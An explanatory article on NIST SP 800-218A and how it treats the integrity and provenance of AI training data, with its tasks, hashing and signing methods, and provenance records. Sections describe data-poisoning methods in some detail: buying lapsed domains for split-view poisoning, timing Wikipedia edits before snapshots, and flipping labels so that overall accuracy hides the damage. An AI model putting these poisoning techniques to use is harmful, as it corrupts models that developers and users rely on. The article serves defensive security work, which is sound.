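# NIST SP 800-218A on the Integrity and Provenance of AI Training Data

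## How SP 800-218A brings data into the software supply chain

NIST Special Publication 800-218A is a set of US government recommendations for developing artificial intelligence (AI) models securely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes security guidelines for federal information systems, released it on 26 July 2024. The publication is a "Community Profile" of NIST's older and more general Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which means it keeps the framework's list of practices and adds to it for AI models. Many of the additions concern the data developers use to train a model, fine-tune it for a particular purpose, align its behaviour with their wishes, and test it. The SSDF had no tasks for this data. Under the Profile, developers should protect, trace and check it much as they would program code.

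### The framework and the order that extended it

A software supply chain consists of everything that goes into a program before it reaches its user, and the people and firms that provide it. It includes libraries of ready-made code, the tools that turn source code into a running program, and the servers that distribute the result. Few developers write all of this themselves, so an attacker who cannot break into a well-defended organisation may tamper with something it installs. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a network management product, which customers installed as routine maintenance. AI has added pre-trained models to the chain, and *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* lists them, alongside compromised development tools and tampered libraries, among the main routes by which attackers bring malicious models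 into other people's software.

NIST first published the SSDF as a white paper in April 2020 and issued version 1.1 in February 2022. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists four groups of practices, abbreviated throughout the Profile: Prepare the Organization (PO), Protect the Software (PS), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice contains numbered tasks. PW.4.4, for example, is a task within the fourth practice of the PW group. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the choice of tools to the developer. It also gives buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary, so a buyer can ask about a specific task by number.

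Federal purchasing already used that vocabulary when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and secure development of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models". It defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Extending the SSDF brought AI developers into a framework that software suppliers and agencies already knew.

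At its workshop on 17 January 2024, NIST asked participants whether something other than an SSDF profile would meet the order's demand more effectively, according to Beveridge's slides from the event, *Secure Use of LLMs and Gen AI Systems* (2024). Akin's *NIST Hosts Workshop on Secure AI Software Development* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and the security firm HiddenLayer among the participants, and reports a recurring theme that AI security has much in common with existing practice for cloud services and "big data". Friedman's *NIST sees opportunity to update secure software attestation common form* (2024) reports that NIST's Kevin Stine told the workshop the AI work could eventually lead to changes in the SSDF itself for procurement purposes.

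### Why data counts as part of the software

The data that a conventional program reads, such as the salary records in a payroll system, does not change the program's code. Training a model, however, adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model reproduces patterns in its training examples. Those weights then determine what the model does, so someone who alters the examples can alter the model's behaviour without changing any of the code that the developer's colleagues review.

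The Profile itself, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), describes the "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" as a challenge particular to AI. It adds that developers may acquire training datasets from unknown, untrusted sources, and that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. If a developer cannot reliably find hidden behaviour in a finished model, checking the data that went into it becomes more important.

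Developers can use ordinary engineering methods to version and reproduce the source code that defines a model's architecture. The final weights, though, exist only after training and fine-tuning, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot fully track all the collection, processing and training that produced them. They advise developers to apply secure practices in full where possible, go as far as they can elsewhere, and document which parts remain uncovered.

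A developer who takes up a dataset faces three separate questions: whether it has changed since someone approved it (integrity), where it came from (provenance), and whether training on it would make the model behave as an attacker wants (data poisoning). Answering either of the first two does not settle the third. For example, a company might download a collection of web pages and use a cryptographic hash (a short value computed from the file) to confirm that its copy matches the publisher's. If an attacker had edited some of the pages before the publisher gathered them, the copy would be intact but still poisoned. Knowing the source is also not enough to tell whether data is poisoned, since a well-known publisher can pass on poisoned material without realising it, and text of unknown authorship can be harmless.

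The Profile has a task for each question: PS.1.2 on protecting data from unauthorised change, PW.3.2 on tracking its provenance, and PW.3.1 on analysing it for poisoning and other defects. Its wording does not always distinguish them. Both PW.3 tasks come under a practice headed "Confirm the Integrity" of model data, although they go well beyond integrity in the usual security sense. A team that read only the heading could compare hashes and wrongly consider the job finished.

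### How to read the table

Almost all of the guidance in SP 800-218A is in one twelve-page table with five columns, the first two of which give the practice and the task. Tags mark any wording that differs from the older framework, SSDF 1.1, as either "Modified from SSDF 1.1" or "Not part of SSDF 1.1". Six tasks are tagged "Not part of SSDF 1.1", and four of them deal with model data.

The third column gives each task a priority. "High" means the task is critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, "medium" means it directly supports that security, and "low" means it helps secure development in general but is usually no more important than most other tasks. Booth and colleagues offer these ratings as a starting point for organisations to set their own.

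The fourth column holds the advice specific to AI, in three kinds of entry. An R is a recommendation, something the organisation should do. A C is a consideration, something it should consider doing. An N is a note that only gives information. The letter and a number follow the task's identifier, so PW.4.4.R1 is the first recommendation under PW.4.4. The difference between R and C matters in practice because an organisation can satisfy a C by considering the suggestion and declining it. Where the column reads "No additions to SSDF 1.1", the reader has to go back to the framework, and Booth and colleagues warn against using the Profile without it. The last column lists related passages in other guidance, such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

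These are the tasks that bear most directly on model data:

| Task | Subject | Priority | Relation to SSDF 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.1.3 | Telling suppliers the security requirements | Medium | Modified |
| PS.1.2 | Protecting model data from unauthorised access and change | High | New |
| PW.3.1 | Analysing data before use | High | New |
| PW.3.2 | Tracking provenance | Medium | New |
| PW.3.3 | Including adversarial samples, inputs crafted to mislead a model | Medium | New |
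| PW.4.4 | Verifying acquired components | High | Unchanged |

Booth and colleagues say their recommendations cover what to do but not how to do it. They were considering adding a column of implementation examples in a future version, each a one-sentence suggestion for carrying out a task. The omission does little harm for tasks inherited from SSDF 1.1, because that framework includes its own examples. The four new data tasks have no counterpart in SSDF 1.1, so neither document gives developers examples for them.

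### Acquired datasets and the duties of each party

PW.4.4, an inherited task, places data in the supply chain more plainly than any other task in SP 800-218A. The inherited text covers verifying that commercial, open-source and other third-party components comply with the organisation's requirements throughout their life cycles. The first recommendation widens what counts as a component. Organisations should verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired AI models and other AI components before using them, including datasets for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning models, reward models (which score a model's outputs during training), adaptation layers and configuration parameters. The second recommendation is to scan and thoroughly test acquired models and their components for vulnerabilities and malicious content.

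Under SP 800-218A, a company that downloads a public dataset to fine-tune a customer-service model would treat it like an unfamiliar code library. Before training begins, the company checks that the file is the one its publisher released, finds out who compiled it and from what, and looks for harmful content. The company decides how strict those checks are, because it verifies components against requirements "as defined by the organization", and it can't verify datasets until it has defined requirements for them.

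PW.4.4 is also stricter about provenance than the tasks written specifically for data. Under PW.3, Booth and colleagues recommend verifying provenance "when known" and note that it is not always known. PW.4.4.R1 has no such qualification. The same allowance presumably applies, since an organisation cannot verify an origin that nobody recorded, but Booth and colleagues do not state this.

A buyer who acquires only a finished model has no dataset to examine and depends on the producer for information about the training data. Booth and colleagues make disclosure of the data's provenance only a consideration. The buyer can seek more through PO.1.3, which calls for communicating requirements to all third parties that provide commercial components. Its one AI-specific recommendation is to include the security of AI model development among those requirements. The Profile does not specify what such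 a requirement might contain. Booth, Ogata and colleagues' *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (2025), a draft revision, gives more concrete general examples, including writing security requirements into contracts, having suppliers attest that they comply, and requiring provenance data and a means of verifying integrity for every component. Applied to a model, the last example could oblige the producer to document its training data. This approach works only if the buyer can negotiate with a supplier. When a volunteer posts a dataset online, there is no contract, so the buyer has to rely on the checks in PW.4.4.

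These duties fall to the three audiences the Profile names: AI model producers, which develop their own models; AI system producers, which build software around a model; and AI system acquirers, which obtain products or services that use such systems. Each may be a different company. Booth and colleagues expect the parties to share responsibility, and suggest that an acquirer make an agreement specifying who carries out each practice and task and how each party will attest that it has done so. They mention attestations of the integrity and provenance of training datasets as evidence a developer might keep. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly recommends, in its guidance on AI supply chains, that organisations put cyber security requirements and a model of shared responsibility into contracts. Neither document settles who should do what when the parties disagree, and a small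 acquirer may have little power to insist on terms with a large model producer.

### Scope, and a request for more

Organisations outside government may use the Profile voluntarily. Booth and colleagues state that it is "not a checklist to follow" and expect readers to adapt or omit items after weighing risk, cost, feasibility and applicability. A company with reasons for skipping a high-priority data task could therefore still describe its approach as consistent with the Profile. A buyer told that a supplier "follows SP 800-218A" needs to ask which tasks the supplier performs and how.

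The Profile covers cybersecurity practices for data used in model development, including the sourcing of that data. It does not cover the rest of data governance and management, or the deployment and operation of AI systems. Booth and colleagues treat privacy, intellectual property and bias as separate risks and refer readers to other NIST publications for them, although PW.3.1 does include bias among the things to look for in a dataset. A dataset could therefore pass every check in the Profile and still contain copyrighted books or personal records that the developer had no right to use.

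The Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association with more than 200 institutional members, commented on the draft during the consultation. It noted the draft's many references to the software development life cycle, the steps from design to maintenance, and suggested presenting the document as input to an "Artificial Intelligence Development Life Cycle" instead, to highlight the steps that AI development adds or changes. It also argued that most organisations will be unable or unwilling to build their own AI systems and will rely on outside suppliers, so more detail on managing supply chains was "essential", in this document or another. It asked whether the recommendations would apply to the supply chains, the resulting products, or both.

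The final text keeps the general life cycle for consistency with SSDF 1.1, according to a footnote that also encourages organisations to adapt the guidance to whatever machine-learning life cycle they use. Consistency helps companies that already follow the SSDF, since they can add the AI entries to existing procedures. But collecting, cleaning and labelling data are major stages of building a model, and the advice on them is scattered across tasks in several groups. M3AAWG's complaint about supply chains still applies, because the guidance on them consists of three recommendations, in PW.4.4 and PO.1.3, on checking acquired data and telling suppliers the requirements.

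### Authors and present status

Six people wrote the Profile. Harold Booth, Murugiah Souppaya, Apostol Vassilev and Michael Ogata worked at NIST, Martin Stanley at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Karen Scarfone at the consultancy Scarfone Cybersecurity. The Profile does not identify who wrote which passages. Souppaya and Scarfone had also written SSDF 1.1, which has the same structure, with Donna Dodson. Souppaya has since left NIST. The December 2025 draft of SSDF 1.2 lists Souppaya as an author and former NIST employee, and credits the new changes to Booth, Ogata and Karen Kent. ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, lists Souppaya as working at HP after a NIST career that included software supply chain security.

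President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the Profile, on 20 January 2025, in an order that, by Baker Tilly's account, rescinded 78 actions of the previous administration. The Profile survived because NIST had issued it under its statutory responsibilities for federal information security, which do not depend on the order. A January 2025 copy of the SSDF page, NIST (2025), described the Profile as supporting Executive Order 14110, but the April 2026 version omits that sentence. In January 2026, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) still listed the Profile among the agency's current work on AI security, with Booth presenting it. In spring 2026, the July 2024 edition was still the only one on the Profile's publication page.

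The Profile builds on SSDF 1.1, which NIST is revising. NIST released a draft of SSDF 1.2 on 17 December 2025 in response to a later order, Executive Order 14306, and planned a final version by 31 March 2026. NIST's summary of the changes lists two new practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on reliable software updates, along with revised examples and references. It lists none of the Profile's data tasks, so the draft does not carry out the merger that Stine had raised as a possibility. In mid-April 2026, after the planned date, NIST's project page had no final version and still presented 1.1 as the version in force. There is little later evidence. Comply Defense's glossary entry *Secure Software Development Framework* refers to version 1.2 as released but does not distinguish a draft from a final text.

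Federal suppliers no longer face a general duty to attest to SSDF practices. The duty came from a 2022 memorandum of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-22-18, and suppliers met it with a standard form that Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces to the SolarWinds attack. On 23 January 2026 OMB's director rescinded that memorandum and a companion in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calling the processes they imposed "unproven and burdensome". Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disputed that they were burdensome. Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* argues that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements anyway, and complains instead that the form covered only a subset of the framework. That subset followed an executive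 order of May 2021 and did not include the data tasks, which NIST wrote three years later.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that each agency now decides whether to obtain attestations and whether to use the SSDF. Vought's memorandum lists SP 800-218 among the resources agencies can use but does not mention SP 800-218A. A supplier of AI to the government therefore has to follow the Profile's data tasks only if an agency writes them into a contract.

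## Data integrity: protecting datasets and detecting changes

Integrity is the easiest of the three data problems to check automatically, because a computer can compare a dataset with a record of its approved state without interpreting the contents. The Profile recommends that developers should restrict who can change model data and monitor it for changes, but it doesn't specify how.

### Restricting access and watching for changes

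The only recommendation in the main task, PS.1.2, is that developers should continuously monitor the integrity of model data and, if the data is not public, its confidentiality. Integrity matters even for public data because an intruder can alter the developer's copy. Test data also needs protection because someone who can edit it can hide a fault that testing would have exposed.

Booth and colleagues add, only as a consideration, that developers might store the data securely for later reference "if feasible". A developer whose check detects a change can't reverse it without a clean copy. Stored data is also useful after an incident. A note under RV.3.1, the task on analysing the causes of vulnerabilities, says that reviewing the data can help identify some of those causes.

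Two tasks on the development environment support PS.1.2. PO.5.1, which covers separating and protecting environments, recommends applying the principle of least privilege to training pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data and feed it to the model. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. For example, a labelling contractor might be able to submit labels but not overwrite the approved dataset, and the training program might be able to read the data but not change it. Developers should also continuously monitor training activity in the pipelines.

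PO.5.3 extends security monitoring to every part of the environment that hosts a model or related resources, including training datasets. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity "involving an AI model" passes a risk threshold. Read literally, that wording doesn't cover suspicious edits to a dataset, although a team already monitoring its datasets would have little reason to ignore them.

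PS.1.3 deals with model weights, and its first recommendation is to keep them separate from the data. Booth and colleagues don't explain why. Separation would likely prevent one stolen password or badly configured server from exposing both.

These controls make tampering harder, but they do not establish that today's copy of a dataset is the one the team approved. SP 800-218A names tools that could do this for model weights. PS.1.3.R4 lists cryptographic hashes and digital signatures among the extra protections developers should choose from according to risk, and PS.2.1.R1 recommends that producers supply hashes or signatures for a released model and its components. PS.1.2, the task on protecting data, names no mechanism, and the Profile has no implementation examples. A developer could count datasets as "components" under PS.2.1, as PW.4.4 does, but PS.2.1 covers what a producer gives its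 customers, not the data in its own storage. Developers can still use hashes and signatures for datasets, because both work on any file.

### Checking a dataset step by step

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a value of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same value. A single hash over a whole dataset would reveal a change but not its location. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, can do both. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, describes one for a collection of traffic recordings, each labelled with a type of vehicle. The procedure runs as follows:

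1. Hash each recording, and any file derived from it for training.
2. Join each recording's identifier, label and file hashes together, and hash the result. This value is a "leaf" of the tree.
3. Hash the leaves in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and continue until one value remains. This is the "root".
4. Sign the root and publish it or store it away from the data.
5. Before training, recompute the root from the data on disk, verify the signature on the stored root, and compare the two. If they differ, stop.

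Suppose a dataset has four recordings, labelled truck, car, bus and car, with leaves A, B, C and D. Using a hash function H, the developer computes P = H(A, B), Q = H(C, D) and the root, R = H(P, Q). An intruder then changes the first label from truck to car. The audio file is unchanged, so its hash still matches, but the label is part of leaf A, so A, P and R all change. The new root does not match the signed one, so training stops.

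If the team kept the whole tree, it can also find the altered record. Q still matches and P does not, so the change is in the first pair. B still matches, so the change is in A. Each level halves the number of candidates, so finding a single change among a million records takes about 20 levels. A team that had hashed only the audio files would have missed the change. Stokes, England and Kane avoid that mistake in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* with a signed "manifest" that covers both data and labels.

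Changing a few labels can make a classifier fail on one class while barely affecting its overall accuracy. In a set of about 9,600 recordings, Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars and trained a small classifier on the result. It classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up under 3% of the recordings. The 48 labels were roughly a quarter of all the truck examples used for training, so the experiment doesn't show that changing 0.5% of any dataset would have the same effect. Measuring accuracy for each vehicle type would have exposed the problem, but only after training.

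A hash protects data only if the attacker cannot replace the hash as well. Someone who can write to both the dataset and the stored root could change a label, compute a new root and save it, and the comparison would succeed. To prevent this, the developer signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid for that root. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered root.

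The signature also links the approved version to whoever holds the key, but it does not show that the signer examined the data, so a poisoned dataset can have a valid signature. An intruder could also restore an older version of the data with its genuine signature. Stokes and colleagues therefore propose recording each manifest in a ledger that preserves the order of publication, because an attacker may have set the clock that dates a signature.

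Stokes and colleagues allow for verifying a dataset once before training, or continuously during training if the data arrives as a stream. A single check before training cannot catch changes made later. Dividing the data into chunks with separate hashes lets a developer verify each chunk as the training program loads it. This takes some planning, because training programs read examples in batches, and developers who experiment with the batch size need a set of hashes for each size.

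### The joint guidance of May 2025

Ten months after the Profile, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data protection more fully than the Profile and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

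PS.1.2 covers only continuous monitoring, but NSA and its partners specify when to sign data and when to check it. An organisation should sign a dataset when it takes it in, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. Where feasible, the data should then sit in a signed database that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. For example, a cropped image that someone intends to keep becomes a new entry with a record of what changed. The organisation should verify the database's certificate at each training run. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

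An append-only database is awkward when an organisation has to remove data, and NSA and its partners accept that older material may need deleting when it is no longer relevant. A legitimate deletion would change the root of a Merkle tree just as tampering does, so someone with authority has to approve and sign the new version.

They also recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Dahme explains that records of training data may need to remain trustworthy for a decade or more, and that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today. Dahme's design uses ML-DSA, a signature standard that NIST published in August 2024, and keeps SHA-256 for the tree because known quantum attacks do not weaken it enough to matter.

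### Web data that changes after publication

Checking a dataset's integrity requires a trusted original to compare against, and many large public image datasets do not include one. Because of size, copyright and privacy, their publishers distribute only a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each image. Users then download the images from the original sites, where they may have changed since the publisher compiled the list.

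In 2022 and 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how easily an attacker could have exploited this. Their first attack, "split-view poisoning", relies on the fact that domain names lapse when their owners stop paying. Whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what its old addresses return. The researchers counted the images on lapsed domains in ten datasets and checked what the domains cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images. A budget of $1,000 went further:

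| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tended to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release. It had taken nearly a year to collect, and an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. A publisher therefore needs to record each image's hash when it collects the image rather than when it releases the list.

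These shares are small, but an attack needs little data. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six domains for each one, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

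In their second attack, "frontrunning", the content is already malicious when the publisher copies it. Wikipedia releases snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an edit made shortly before the copying stays in that snapshot permanently. Using past records and making no edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

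Hashes stop the first attack but not the second. If the publisher recorded a hash for each image while compiling the list, the user's software can discard any image that no longer matches. A poisoned snapshot matches its published hash because the malicious edit was made before the snapshot was hashed. To counter the second attack, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They calculated that copying in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, provided that attackers did not keep restoring their edits.

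### What dataset maintainers have done since

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. According to its documentation, img2dataset computes a hash by default but compares it with a published one only if the user turns that option on. Two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, suggest that this is a weakness. Both already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

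Hashes added late also protect less. Carlini and colleagues had no original LAION-400M images to compare against because nobody had saved them. The dataset's current hashes were presumably computed from a later download, so they would not reveal earlier changes.

Strict checking discards a lot of data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched a copy from 2018. Websites routinely resize and recompress images, and either change alters the hash. A user who enforced the check would have discarded more than 60% of the available images, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small visual changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

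LAION, the non-profit organisation behind LAION-5B, has since had to remove content that was harmful from the start. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the dataset with lists of links and image hashes from child protection organisations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that this removed 2,236 links. Because a match identified an image as known illegal material, the method could find only what those organisations had already catalogued. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the database stores a hash of each image file alongside its address, so users can also detect later changes.

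Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem before Carlini and colleagues published. Two years later, NSA and its partners said the snapshots were still taken at known times, and repeated the advice to randomise the order or allow time for review. They were more pessimistic about general web crawls, which have neither a trusted first version to hash nor moderators to catch bad edits. One partial remedy is to accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate sites. NSA and its partners advised organisations without the resources to vet crawled data not to use it until some "trust infrastructure" exists.

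## Provenance: recording where data came from

Provenance records cover a dataset's history, including who made it, who has held it and what they did to it. An integrity check doesn't cover this history, so a dataset can match its signed hash even if nobody knows who made it. The Profile recommends keeping provenance records, but NIST defines provenance in two ways, and one definition covers far more of this history than the other.

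### Two definitions

The Profile's glossary defines provenance as metadata about the "origination or source" of data, wording it takes from NIST's Privacy Framework. A footnote in SSDF 1.1 gives a fuller definition, quoted from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems. There, provenance is a chronology that covers where a system or component and its data came from, how they developed, who has owned them, where they have been and any changes to them. That history may also include the people and processes that made the changes. The December 2025 draft of SSDF 1.2 keeps this definition.

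Suppose a company downloads a file of customer questions from a public website. A contractor removes duplicates and corrects some labels, and the file then spends six months on a shared drive that forty people can edit. A record that meets only the glossary's definition would give the website and perhaps the date, but omit the contractor, the corrections and the shared drive. If the finished model later malfunctions because someone changed the labels, an investigator with that record would examine the website and find nothing wrong.

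The Profile doesn't specify which definition applies to which task, and developers will see both because they have to read it alongside SSDF 1.1. The fuller definition is safer because other parts of the Profile call for records of how developers processed the data.

Under SP 800-53's provenance control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, organisations also consider procedures for deciding who maintains provenance records, passing them to another organisation, and preventing unauthorised changes to them. Preventing such changes matters because an attacker who can edit a dataset's history can make a bad source look trustworthy.

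### What the Profile recommends

Advice on provenance is spread over several tasks, and its strength varies:

| Entry | Content | Priority of the task | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.3.2 | Track provenance when known, and document which data lack it | Medium | Task |
| PW.3.1.R1 | Verify provenance, when known, before using data | High | Recommendation |
| PO.3.3.N1 | Attestations of dataset provenance as an example of evidence | Medium | Note |
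| PS.3.1.R1 and R3 | Track the tools that prepare data, and document the training process | Low | Recommendations |
| PS.3.2.R1 | Track the provenance of a model, its components and derivatives | Medium | Recommendation |
| PS.3.2.C1 | Disclose the provenance of model data | Medium | Consideration |

SP 800-218A puts verifying provenance under a high-priority task but gives tracking it only medium priority, which is slightly odd because verification depends on tracking. It also doesn't explain how to verify an origin. A developer could ask the publisher to confirm the hash of a purchased text file, or look for an archived copy of a web page from the same date. These checks support the claim about where the text came from, but they don't establish who wrote it.

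PO.3.3 covers setting up tools to produce evidence of secure practices. An attestation of provenance might be a signed statement from the engineer who collected a set of web pages, confirming that the attached list of addresses is complete. Such a statement is only as reliable as the engineer's knowledge. Organisations also decide what evidence they want, so they can leave out dataset attestations.

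PS.3.1 comes closest to addressing the "changes" in the fuller definition, though it has a low priority. It covers archiving the files and supporting data for each release. Its recommendations include tracking versions of the tools that collect, pre-process and transform data, and documenting the entire training process, including preprocessing. If a cleaning script turns out to be faulty, a developer who has recorded which version processed which data can find every dataset affected.

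PS.3.2 covers collecting, maintaining and sharing provenance data for all components of a release. Its first recommendation mentions training libraries, frameworks and pipelines but not datasets, although PW.4.4 treats acquired datasets as components. Disclosing where the training data came from is listed separately, as something to consider. A producer could therefore follow every recommendation under PS.3.2 while giving customers a full account of its software libraries and no information about its training data.

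### Recording provenance during development

Developers find it much easier to record provenance as they work than to reconstruct it later. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's approach, reports that provenance is difficult to add to existing training workflows. Tools for tracking dataset versions are less mature than those for code, so cleaning or copying may change a dataset's contents without changing its version number. Engineers often train models in improvised steps that no central file describes, and some training libraries let them add data to a run that has already started.

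Google gives every version of a dataset a unique identifier, which lets it link a training job to the exact version used. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend saving each transformed dataset separately, with its own provenance document and a link to the original. Following these links backwards gives the chronology in the SSDF's definition of provenance.

A developer can collect provenance information automatically in three ways. The first is to add logging to the software libraries that read and write data, but this misses any program that reads the data some other way. The second is to search low-level logs of file access, which cover everything but are hard to match to particular datasets. The third is to run each job in a closed environment that blocks any input missing from a declared list. This gives the most reliable record if the organisation makes every team use it. A small company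 fine-tuning a single model can simply keep a file of records next to the data and update it at each step.

### A worked example

Imagine a company that wants to fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions. It assembles 10,000 examples from text it has licensed, pages it has scraped from the web, and replies that another model generated. While sorting the scraped pages, an employee discovers that 500 of them came from an old folder with no record of their source. The company gives those pages their own entry:

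| Dataset | Origin | Custody and changes | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chats (6,000) | Publisher, under a contract of 3 February | Contractor removed customers' names on 10 February | How the publisher selected the chats |
| Forum pages (3,000) | Twelve forums, with an address and download time for each page | Version 1.3 of a script removed menus and duplicates | Who wrote the posts, and whether a model wrote any of them |
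| Old folder (500) | Unknown | Employee found it on a shared drive on 20 February | Source, author, date and earlier changes; a search of logs and the web on 21 February found no match |
| Generated replies (500) | Version 2 of a named model, from a saved file of prompts | Employee rejected 80 other replies as inaccurate | What data the model's developer trained it on |

The generated replies are the easiest of the three named sources to misdescribe. Labeling them "created in-house" would be true under the glossary's definition, but it would leave out the model that wrote them, which matters because a model can pass on some of its traits through the text it generates. The Profile has no separate advice on model-generated data, so the general wording of PW.3.2 applies.

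The company can put these entries in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover datasets. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists the machine-learning version of CycloneDX among ready-made tools for recording provenance.

In CycloneDX, each of the four datasets becomes a component of type "data". The component has fields for a name, version, supplier, licence and hash, and a "governance" field for the people or organisations responsible for the data. A "pedigree" field lists the components from which this one derives, with notes on what changed. The company would create a fifth component for the combined set of 10,000 examples and list the other four as its ancestors. The entry for the fine-tuned model then refers to the combined set. If one of the forums later turns out to have hosted poisoned text, the company can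 follow these links to every model that used it.

The old folder is harder to record. The supplier field is optional, so a file that omits it is still valid, but a reader can't tell whether the company looked for the supplier and failed or forgot to fill in the field. The company should write "source unknown" in the pedigree notes, with the date and extent of its search. It could also add a machine-readable custom property, but a customer's software can use that property only if the two companies have agreed on its meaning. SPDX has comparable fields for how a dataset was collected and pre-processed, and a "trained on" relationship to connect it to a model.

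Software can check whether a bill of materials has the right structure, but not whether its entries are true. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a bill of materials lists what is in a product, whereas signed provenance also records how it was made and protects that record against later changes. They add that data provenance alone does not show whether anyone has tampered with the data, so the company still needs hashes and signatures.

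### Does "when known" excuse ignorance?

The draft of the Profile was stricter than the final version. It called for developers to track the provenance of all model data and verify it before use, with no exception for data of unknown origin, according to the wording reproduced in comments from OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to revise both recommendations. The final version added "when known" to both, along with the duty to document which data have no known provenance.

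One objection to the change is that it rewards developers for not investigating where their data came from. A company that downloads a dataset without looking into its history has very little to track or verify. PW.3.2 doesn't specify how hard a developer should look before recording an origin as unknown.

Booth and colleagues reply, in effect, that recording the gap is useful in itself. In a note under PW.3.2, they recommend tracking unknown provenance as well as known provenance "for security purposes". They don't explain the benefit, but the example shows it. The company could screen the 500 pages from the old folder more closely, train a version of the model without them, or leave them out. If the model had problems, the company could check those pages first. The original wording would have left an honest developer with old data unable to comply, and might have encouraged others to guess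 where their data came from.

Audits of public datasets lend some support to both sides. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly of the kind developers use for fine-tuning. Legal and machine-learning specialists traced each one through hosting sites, code repositories and research papers to find its sources, creators and licences. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the researchers reported error rates above 50% in the sites' licence information. Their tracing reduced the share with no specified licence to about 30%.

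That reduction strengthens the objection, because it shows that most of the missing information existed and researchers could find it. A developer who relied on the hosting site would have recorded many licences as unknown when an afternoon's research might have identified them. But even specialists found no licence for about 30% of the datasets, so a rule without exceptions would have been impossible to follow. The error rate also supports PW.3.1.R1, since a developer who copied the sites' information without verifying it would often have been wrong. The audit measured licences, though, so it gives no estimate of how many datasets have an unknown author or contain poisoned text.

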